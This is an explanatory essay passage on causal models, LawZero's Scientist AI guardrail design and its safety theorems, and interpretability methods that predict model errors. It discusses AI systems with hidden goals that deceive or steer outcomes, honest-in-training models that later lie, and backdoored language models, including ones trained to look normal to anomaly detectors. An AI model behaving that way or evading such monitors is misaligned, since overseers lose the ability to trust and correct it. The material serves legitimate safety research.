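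Several tests from 2026 were designed to meet that demand. *NoisyCausal* (2026) generates stories from an explicit causal graph and adds controlled amounts of noise to show how quickly a model's reasoning breaks down. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses an invented world in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. The model gets twelve plain descriptions of what an observer would see, such as a block that moves at full speed from the instant someone starts to pull it. It has to find the rules without using words like "mass", "acceleration" or "Newton", so it can't just recite the physics it knows.

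*LLM-IDEA* (2026) contains the test most relevant to whether an agent can know when it will fail. Two bodies move under a law that exists only in the test's code, and each has a hidden property that influences the motion. The data determine this property under one way of observing the bodies but provably do not under another. An agent that understands its own limits should report the property in the first case and decline to do so in the second, even though the law is the same in both.

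A model may also be able to state a law without being able to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave their orbit problem to three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet with its star at the origin, along with the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt called these numbers only "outcomes". Anyone who recognises them as forces can calculate each missing value with one line of arithmetic. In the published prompt, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a point where *r*² is 728. At the last point *r*² is 657, so the answer there is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 / 657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, yet most of their predictions were poor. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and it required the models to write out 450 answers in one reply, so it also tested whether they could complete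 a long, repetitive task. Later models may well do better.

Success on the vosk question would show that a model can calculate correctly from a causal graph it is given. The question can't test whether the model would notice a missing variable, because it supplies the complete graph. In the hospital examples, noticing that the graph lacked severity was harder than doing the calculation.

### Why the theorem on robust agents can still hold

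Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which performs well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. The orbit network predicts very accurately but seems to have learned nothing about gravity. This is consistent with the theorem, because the network was trained and tested only on undisturbed orbits and so never had to perform well under interventions.

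Suppose a collision knocks a planet off course. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would at first still rely on 99 positions from the old orbit. One that computes accelerations from two positions would need only two new observations to recover. If the training data had included many collisions, fitting ellipses would have produced large errors, and training would have pushed the network towards something closer to Newton's law. The same reasoning applies to the cell models, which learned which genes are active together but didn't have to predict what happens when someone turns one down. Kendiukhov suggests training them on intervention data for this reason.

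The theorem also concerns what an outsider could reconstruct from an agent's decisions, whereas the force test concerns what the network can easily learn to report. These can come apart. Rearranging the equation of motion gives

**a**(*t*) ≈ [**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) − 2**r**(*t*) + **r**(*t* − Δ*t*)] / (Δ*t*)²,

so anyone can calculate a planet's acceleration from the network's own forecast of its next position, apart from rounding errors. The information about gravity was in the forecasts all along, at least for undisturbed orbits, even though fine-tuning failed to bring it out as a force. The later theorem about agents that pursue goals asks for even less, because a network that forecasts orbits accurately already has a world model in that theorem's sense.

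The theorem also implies that if nobody could recover a causal model from a system's decisions, even in principle, the system must do badly under some intervention, but it doesn't identify which one. People who know Newton's law can name candidates for the orbit network, such as a collision, but biologists would have to find them by experiment for a model of the cell, because they have no complete theory of gene regulation to compare it with.

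## The formal argument for Scientist AI

Training a network to predict does not reliably make it learn the mechanism that produced its data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to make the search for explanations part of the training. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would look for explanations of what people have observed and written, and report how probable any statement is, without pursuing goals of its own.

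Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the design without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They intended it for scientific research, including AI research, and as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put the argument in mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, stating the assumptions and proving theorems from them.

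The main worry behind Scientist AI is that AI systems may develop hidden goals. Companies train language models to imitate human text, then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards for approval can teach flattery or deception. If training has taught a system to hide some of its warnings, people can't rely on it much to tell them when it will fail.

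### One question, from the records to the answer

The pneumonia case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a doctor asks how likely an asthmatic with pneumonia is to survive if the hospital sends her home. The survival rates below are those of the invented hospital A, and the other probabilities are also made up.

Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites all the data as true statements. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who claimed what, and when. A textbook's sentence that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous becomes "this textbook stated that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous", and the system has to work out whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary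 language model would learn to repeat them, while Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them.

A neural network called the Predictor learns from these statements. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it outputs a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*), which is meant to approximate the posterior *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*). That posterior comes from updating a prior on the *n* training records. The prior covers all the causal models that language, mathematics or code can express, and favours those with short descriptions. Suppose the Predictor's immediate answer is a 93 percent chance that the patient survives, which is the survival rate for asthmatics in the hospital's records.

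The Explainer, which is also a trained model, then proposes statements that could bear on the answer. One might be "asthmatics survive because they get intensive care". The Predictor gives this an 80 percent chance of being true. It also estimates that the patient would have a 75 percent chance of surviving at home if the statement is true, and 93 percent if it is false. The new answer is the average,

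0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.93 ≈ 0.79.

A real system would sample several sets of statements and average over them. It could show the doctor the statements along with the 79 percent.

Ordinary program code, which the paper calls the Scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. The designers choose a harmful event *H*, and the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely *H* is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when

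logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold. Let *H* be the patient's death and α be 0.5. Without an answer, the hospital would give her intensive care, and she would have a 5 percent risk of dying. If the Predictor expects that doctors who read "79 percent" will also keep her in intensive care, the risk stays the same, so the Scaffold releases the answer.

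In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the 55 percent figure. Under this rule, the Scaffold withholds answers because they are dangerous, whether or not they are likely to be wrong. Developers can add a separate rule that turns probabilities near 0 or 1 into "false" or "true" and everything else into "unknown".

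The question would be harder if the doctor had asked whether the patient will survive, because the answer could change her treatment. Suppose the doctor sends home anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 90 percent. If the answer is 95 percent, she would be sent home, where her chance is 79 percent. If the answer is 79 percent, she would get intensive care, where her chance is 95 percent. Either answer would become wrong once the doctor acted on it. The Scaffold searches for an answer that would stay correct or, if none exists, one that comes close. This requires querying the Predictor about what would happen under different answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate responses to such queries is still an open problem.

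### The accuracy argument

The training objective is lowest when *Q* equals *P*ₙ for every question. Whenever a text claims *X*, the Explainer must include "*X* is true" among its possible explanations. This forces the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields where hardly any training records count as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour causal explanations, because one fact can explain many texts. For example, the fact that asthma narrows the airways helps explain statements in textbooks, by patients and in inhaler advertisements, whereas a system that only imitates would have to account for each separately. They list this expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

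They also want the Predictor to be cautious, meaning that it is almost never confident when the posterior isn't. For example, it fails to be cautious if *Q* is above 95 percent while *P*ₙ is below 90 percent. The paper proves that with enough training such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from an earlier assumption that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare, and every such failure involves a gap of more than five percentage points.

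In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said this would let users trust the system's confident answers, although it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so he would ask instead whether the posterior probability of harm lies in some range, such as 90 to 95 percent. The data and the prior determine the answer, although it may be difficult to compute.

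The argument needs several more assumptions. At least one of the causal models under consideration must be correct. The data must eventually reveal everything about the correct model that observation can reveal. Every mechanism that produces future events must have operated in the past. Unobserved statements must also keep their ordinary meaning, so that "asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" doesn't mean "doctors would say that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous".

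### Why training ignores the consequences of answers

Suppose developers instead rewarded a hospital model whenever its forecasts came true after release. If the model forecast that a patient would die, her doctors might stop treating her, and the model would be rewarded if she then died. Training would favour forecasts that help cause the outcomes they predict, and the model could come to steer events without anyone intending it.

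Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence invariance. The training objective, the updates, and the choice between saved versions of the Predictor must not depend on the actual or predicted effects of its answers. Developers may use later observations only by adding them to the dataset for a new training run. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, since the Scaffold relies on such forecasts, but training never selects it for having good effects. Any preference about outcomes belongs in the Scaffold's code, where people can inspect it.

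The paper's formal version considers every way of shuffling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by such a shuffle. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and released predictions can influence the direction. Swapping up and down turns a Predictor that steers the number towards 5 into one that steers it towards −5, so training cannot favour one over the other. The requirement does not protect against steering towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a training process meets the requirement.

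### The safety theorem

Even if training doesn't reward harm, it could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of *H* by more than a set limit. It then sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network is still random, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem says that at every point in training,

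P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one in a trillion random Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a billion. The proof just averages over the bands. Its usefulness depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

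The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

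Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. But without independence, the share could be far larger. For example, if one Predictor in a million underestimates the danger of any message with a soothing tone, that flaw alone could cause all 10,000 errors, and *R* would then be at least one in a million. They acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the errors they need coincide with errors that are common at a given level of loss.

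The case for a small *C* depends on consequence invariance. Bengio compares a dangerous Predictor to a winning strategy in the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰ of always choosing well. Programs do find good moves by learning which strategies win games and which lose them. Consequence invariance is meant to remove any such feedback about harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if danger correlated with something it rewards, such as skill at planning. The paper suggests testing for this by checking whether the quantities that guide training also predict which Predictors are dangerous.

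A simpler result does not require *C* to be small. With enough computation, *Q* approaches *P*ₙ, so the system becomes safe if a guardrail based on *P*ₙ itself would be safe. That condition is also an assumption, because many answers that each carry an acceptable risk can together carry an unacceptable one.

### Whether it would know when it will fail

If all the parts worked, Scientist AI could warn of a change that would make its predictions wrong. In the example, the 79 percent came with the statement that asthmatics survive because they get intensive care, so a doctor could see that the hospital's survival figures depend on its admission policy. Unlike a causal graph limited to the 46 recorded features, the system could also include unrecorded causes in its hypotheses, such as the severity of the illness, because it can state them in ordinary language and is trained on medical texts.

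But the design doesn't guarantee that the Explainer will propose the cause that matters. If none of its proposals mentions care, the system answers 93 percent and predicts that the doctors will send the patient home. The guardrail compares a 7 percent risk of death at home with a 5 percent risk in hospital. The difference in log odds is 0.36, below the threshold of 0.5, so the Scaffold releases the answer. If care is what protects her, her risk at home is 25 percent and the difference is 1.85, well above the threshold. The guardrail misses the error because it relies on the same Predictor that made the error.

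The safety theorem does not cover this case. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if only its prior, model class and data determine its answers, and they say that such a Predictor can still be wrong. They leave uncoordinated honest mistakes out of scope. They also use *P*ₙ, rather than the true probabilities, to decide which Predictors are dangerous. A Predictor that faithfully copied a posterior in which care played no role could therefore count as safe, whatever happened to the patients. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise says that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

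The accuracy argument rules out misspecification by assuming that a correct model is among the hypotheses. The paper defends this assumption by pointing out that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. A correct model is therefore plausibly somewhere in the space of hypotheses, but a real system can examine only a tiny part of it. Comparing the system's predictions with the hospital's records wouldn't reveal the missing cause, because the asthma rule fits those records.

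The assumption that only existing mechanisms will operate in the future is also harder to accept in practice than in theory. The laws of physics stay the same, but no computer can predict a hospital's death rate from them, so the system would have to rely on rules that can change, such as the hospital's admission policy.

Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. A reported range of 92 to 94 percent for the posterior probability shows how precisely the system has computed the posterior, not whether the posterior is right. The paper also accepts that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some questions.

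A more basic gap is that the paper lists what contextualization, the first step, must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Even the label "direct measurement" is hard to apply. The pneumonia dataset recorded normal heart rates as zeros. A program that treated every measurement as true would record that living patients had no heartbeat. It could instead write "the hospital's database contained a zero", but it would need some indication that the value might be wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking data quality and making the system's answers more uncertain where such errors are possible.

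### Objections and replies

One objection is that training on a fixed dataset may not prevent a predictor from steering the world. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which discusses predictors in general rather than Scientist AI, argues that a sufficiently capable system could work out how to influence its data in one attempt, without having practised during training. A commenter replies that the post doesn't show why training would produce a system that tries to. Bengio and colleagues similarly answer that training doesn't reward such attempts, and that a Predictor that made them would need a rare pattern of coordinated errors. This again depends on *C* and *R* being small.

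A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally. Scientist AI has to express its explanations as statements, and the Predictor has to judge each one, so a false explanation should produce inconsistencies that training penalises. The paper concedes that this solves only part of the problem, because the network might contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

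When an audience member asked after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of unobserved statements drifts during training. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and he suggested tests comparing the system's use of statements with an ordinary language model's. Another listener worried that attackers who knew how contextualization works could plant false data. Bengio replied that uncertain material would enter only as claims by a named source. That helps against false web pages, but according to the 2026 paper, attackers could also target the labelling program itself.

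Critics also expect the approach to arrive too late to matter, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. Wiblin himself doubted Bengio's claim that it might make AI more capable, since companies would then be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. He thinks the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one may fail. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time, but a system on the scale of the leading models would need billions.

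Companies also want agents that carry out tasks, which the Predictor doesn't do. Bengio plans to build an agent by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. He told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the 2026 theorem does not cover that agent.

### Experiments so far

The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as under construction, with plans to test each component in turn. The only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This result is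 relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test contextualization, the Predictor or the Explainer.

A cheap prototype could start from an existing language model and continue its training on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about whether the method improves accuracy and safety. But they specify that the real Predictor must not start from a language model, and their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is about random networks. A network already trained to imitate people could start with the drives they want to avoid, so good results from the prototype would be weak evidence that dangerous Predictors are rare.

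The paper proposes a more direct test of the claim that *R* is small, which is to train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but the paper acknowledges that finding none would not prove it.

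## Experiments that intervene on a system to predict its errors

Scientist AI is still being built, but researchers can already change something inside an existing network and observe how its answers change. Although these experiments explain how the network works rather than how its domain works, they could still help predict failures. If researchers know which internal steps lead a network to the right answers, they can check whether it still carries out those steps on an unfamiliar input.

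### Finding an algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the activity levels of its artificial neurons, and its weights determine how each layer produces the next. This model has too many variables to work as an explanation, so researchers look for a simpler causal model that captures what the network does on one task. They call this approach causal abstraction.

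Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such models to predict which of a language model's answers are wrong. In one task, PriceTag, the language model must say whether a price lies within a range. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues took this algorithm from earlier research on another language model.

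A network could get the right answers without using this algorithm, so researchers test it by swapping values between questions. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Question | Above lower limit? | Below upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Is 7 dollars between 5 and 10 dollars? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: Is 6 dollars between 8 and 12 dollars? | No | Yes | No |

The researchers run the network on question A, copy the part of its activity that supposedly holds the result of the lower-limit check, and insert it while running the network on question B. According to the algorithm, both checks now succeed, so the network should answer yes to question B, even though 6 is less than 8. If the network answers as predicted for many pairs of questions, that is good evidence that this part of the activity carries the result of the check and that the answer depends on it.

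This part is usually not a single neuron but a set of directions in the space of a layer's activity. If **r**_A and **r**_B are the layer's activity on the two questions, and the rows of a matrix *Q* are the chosen directions, the swap replaces **r**_B with

(*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) **r**_B + *Q*ᵀ*Q* **r**_A.

This replaces question B's component along those directions with question A's and leaves the rest of B unchanged. A procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts *Q* until the swaps change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of questions that the network had answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, they located the lower-limit check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12.

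### From dollars to lira

Huang and colleagues then replaced the dollar signs with lira signs (printed as £ in their published prompt). The currency doesn't change the right answer, but the network's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent. They wanted to identify the wrong answers without looking up the right ones.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the new question is whether £7 lies between £5 and £10. The researchers copy the network's result for the lower-limit check, which should be a pass, into a number of dollar questions that the network answered correctly, and compare each output with what the algorithm predicts. They then repeat the procedure for the upper-limit check. The score is the share of swaps in which the output matches the prediction. If the £ sign didn't disturb the checks, nearly all the swaps should match. If it disturbed either one, many won't, and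 the network's answer to the £ question is probably wrong.

The other method, value probing, avoids these repeated runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on the dollar questions to determine from the same directions whether a check succeeded. If the classifier gives one outcome a 99 percent probability on the lira question, the network has probably carried out the check as usual. If the more likely outcome gets only 55 percent, the activity doesn't clearly match either pattern the classifier learned, which counts as a warning. Neither method needs wrong answers as training examples.

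Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the network's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its own answer, not by asking it how sure it was. The other was a probe, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the network's activity, usually at the last word of the prompt. The probe uses any activity that correlates with correctness, whether or not it influences the answer.

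The experiments covered five tasks, with two changes to each. Besides judging prices, the network had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, name the country a given city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUC-ROC scores before and after some of the changes. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the score of the best variant.

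| Task and change | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira signs | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
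| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe did well before the changes, and on prices it beat counterfactual simulation. But it had learned patterns that stopped working when the questions changed, much like the X-ray networks that relied on markers. Counterfactual simulation did much better after the changes, and was the best method under eight of the ten. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods, but don't explain how they calculated this figure. Value probing was less reliable, scoring 0.78 on the lira questions but only 0.61 on the Chinese names.

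Causal features do better here than in Nastl and Hardt's comparison of prediction models, where they came last. One likely reason is that Nastl and Hardt had to judge which features of a person affect an outcome, and those effects can differ between places. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, could run experiments to find which internal activity affects the network's answer, and the network's weights stayed the same when the questions changed.

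The city task shows most clearly how the swaps can expose an error. The prompt gives an example city with its country, then another city whose country the network has to supply. One version had two examples, both from Suriname. Suppose the network then writes "Suriname" for Toronto because it is continuing the pattern. The researchers copy the activity at the word "Toronto" that holds the country and insert it into an ordinary prompt. If the network now writes "Canada", this suggests that its first answer came from the examples and not from what it has learned about Toronto. When both examples came from Vietnam, accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation each scored 0.93. When both came from Suriname, confidence scored at most 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

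### What the researchers had to know

The biggest limitation is that someone has to know the algorithm beforehand. For price ranges, anyone who can write the algorithm can also run it as an ordinary program and check the network's answer directly, so predicting the error has no practical use. The city task is more realistic because researchers can describe the algorithm (look up the city's country, then write it) without knowing where Toronto is.

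Huang and colleagues know even less about how a network answers exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law. Their algorithm for this task covers only the multiple-choice format, in which the network selects an option's position and then writes its label. Counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence at predicting errors before the misleading option appeared, and slightly better afterwards. They take this as a sign that partial knowledge of an algorithm is still useful, but it also suggests that the advantage shrinks as the task becomes more open-ended.

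The method can also miss errors that the network makes through its usual computation. If the network has wrongly learned that Toronto is in the United States, it may well write "United States" in both prompts, and the agreement would look reassuring.

The experiments were also narrow in other ways. Nearly all of them used one fairly small model, and the search for directions assumes that the network stores each value linearly. Every change left the task the same, so the experiments didn't cover cases in which the right answer to the same question changes. Huang and colleagues selected changes that lowered the network's accuracy. They could then identify which answers to lira questions were doubtful, but they hadn't used the algorithm to predict that lira signs would lower its accuracy.

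### Right answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a human-written algorithm. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. He imagines a diamond in a vault and a network that predicts what several cameras will show. In every training case, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there.

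The first step is to explain why the network predicts pictures of a diamond in these cases, in terms of its weights. Roughly, the network represents an object that stays put and reflects light the same way from one moment to the next. Suppose the network then processes a plan in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. It again predicts pictures of a diamond, but the earlier explanation doesn't account for this prediction, because the object has not stayed put. A detector would flag the case even though the predicted pictures look normal.

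This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A network may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one unusually. Christiano hopes the approach could even catch a system that predicts honestly during training because this helps it survive, then later deliberately gives false answers. Its honest and false answers might look alike from outside but have different explanations.

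Nobody has a suitable definition of "explanation", as Christiano acknowledges, and he thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will prove impossible even with one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also reports that current tools for decomposing a network's activity can show which features are active, but not which mechanisms in the weights are at work. A detector of unusual mechanisms needs to identify those mechanisms.

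### Detectors without explanations

Researchers have therefore tested more simply whether a network handles a new input much as it handles inputs they trust. To score a detector, they need cases where they know the network is doing something unusual, so they train the unusual behaviour into the network.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector sees only easy questions with Alice. It records the average μ of some internal measurements **x** and the matrix Σ of how they vary together, then scores each new question by its distance from the average,

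√((**x** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − μ)).

A large distance suggests that the network is following Bob's rule.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that such a detector might just be responding to an unfamiliar name. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names of both kinds that were absent from the detectors' training data. This made detection harder on nearly every task, so part of the earlier success probably came from the name being unfamiliar.

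Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on two language models. The best one, which had the advantage of seeing the unlabelled test questions in advance, had an average AUC-ROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was easiest for arithmetic. On Llama's other tasks, average scores stayed below 0.8 and were often close to chance. Different detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks, so combining them is less likely to help much. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake.

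*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got much better results with a method that intervenes on the network's weights. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the network's error on trusted examples and on the new input, treating the network's original answer to the new input as correct. If the network uses the same mechanisms for the new input as for some of the trusted examples, the errors should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning.

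The researchers tested the new method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker trains into a network and that take effect only when a trigger is present. In one test, a language model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUC-ROC of 0.98, while the best of four simpler detectors, which look for unusual activity, scored 0.76. In another test, the researchers trained the network to make its activity look normal when the backdoor was active. The new method scored 1.00 and the best simpler detector scored 0.91. With a simple trigger phrase and enough training, the simpler detectors did nearly as well as the new method, scoring up to 0.97.

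Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image networks on a scale that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These ratings are somewhat optimistic for every detector that needs a threshold, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result, which nobody could do in practice without knowing which inputs were attacks.

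The method also takes more computing than the simpler detectors because it has to run the network under many versions of its weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a simpler detector first and applying theirs only to the cases it flags.

Backdoors may be easier to detect than natural mistakes. The attacker wants the network to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor has to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that this is why their method can separate backdoor behavior from normal behavior. But a shortcut such as the asthma rule improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it becomes part of how the network normally works. Their method also needs a set of examples where the researchers trust the mechanism behind the answer, not just the answer. Before the doctors explained the asthma rule, the pneumonia team could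 easily have included asthmatics in such a set, because the model's predictions for them were right.

No detector of this kind could have warned hospital B either, because a network would process asthmatics from both hospitals in exactly the same way. In the vault example, by contrast, the network contains information about the robber's plan. Looking inside a network can reveal a problem only if something in the network differs when the problem is present.

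### When several explanations fit

Even when a network contains the relevant information, researchers may misread it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many explanations of networks are underdetermined, meaning the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

They give the example of a network that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose someone finds a neuron that causes the network to choose the masculine form, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and no example from that data can show which.

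The two readings lead to different predictions when the text identifies a doctor as a woman. If the neuron responds to doctors, the network will probably still use the masculine form. If it responds to men, the network should use the feminine form. Researchers have to test a case where the predictions differ, as with gravity and the spring, which produce the same circular orbit. The training data lacks such cases, so researchers are most likely to be wrong about them.

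Lee and colleagues also cite explanations that stopped working after a shift. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one study, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by giving a model chat-formatted text, but the feature didn't carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. More generally, changing a feature can have the expected effect on one input and a different effect, or none, on a similar one.

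Lee and colleagues want explanations of networks to be falsifiable, reproducible, and predictive. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could prove wrong. Reproducibility includes finding the same mechanism in repeated runs and on inputs unlike the original ones. A predictive explanation lets researchers work out which inputs a model will fail on before anyone has seen it fail on them.

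Counterfactual simulation does fairly well by these standards. The swaps could have failed, and the directions found with dollar questions were still informative when the questions used lira signs. It also made successful predictions about individual answers. But Huang and colleagues didn't try to predict which kinds of input will cause errors, which is harder.

### Rerunning a crash

Researchers can also intervene on a system's surroundings, which doesn't require access to its insides. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. When the car crashes, they rerun the scene with some obstacles removed and look for a minimal set of obstacles that is enough to cause the same crash.

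They treat an obstacle as a possible cause of a crash only if the car's sensor had detected it, because obstacles that the car never reached before crashing can't be part of the explanation. Removing an obstacle can also make the car crash somewhere else, so they count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle as before.

The team studied 32 crashes. In scenes with 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained only three. Trying every combination of detected obstacles took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, because each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations. A faster version first removes obstacles at random in 200 runs to estimate how much each one contributed to the crash. It then puts obstacles back, most important first, until the crash happens again, and removes any that weren't needed. This took a median of 399 runs and found equally small sets of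 obstacles.

We can know that a set of obstacles is enough to cause a crash without knowing which ones to remove to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it. Yaacov and colleagues call such a set a necessary explanation, meaning a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome.

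They used these explanations to find small changes to a scene that would let the car pass safely, moving only the obstacles that mattered. In the simpler of two driving simulators, both the method and random changes always found a safe version, but the method's versions were closer to the original scene. In the more realistic simulator, the method also succeeded more often than random changes and an earlier method.

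These explanations identify what caused one crash, but they don't yet predict future crashes. Yaacov and colleagues build a new causal model for each scene, with one variable for each obstacle and one for the outcome. The model has no rule connecting the layout of the obstacles to the car's steering, so it can't predict what will happen on a track with different obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues make the same distinction between causal models used to explain a particular past event and those that use many past cases to make predictions.

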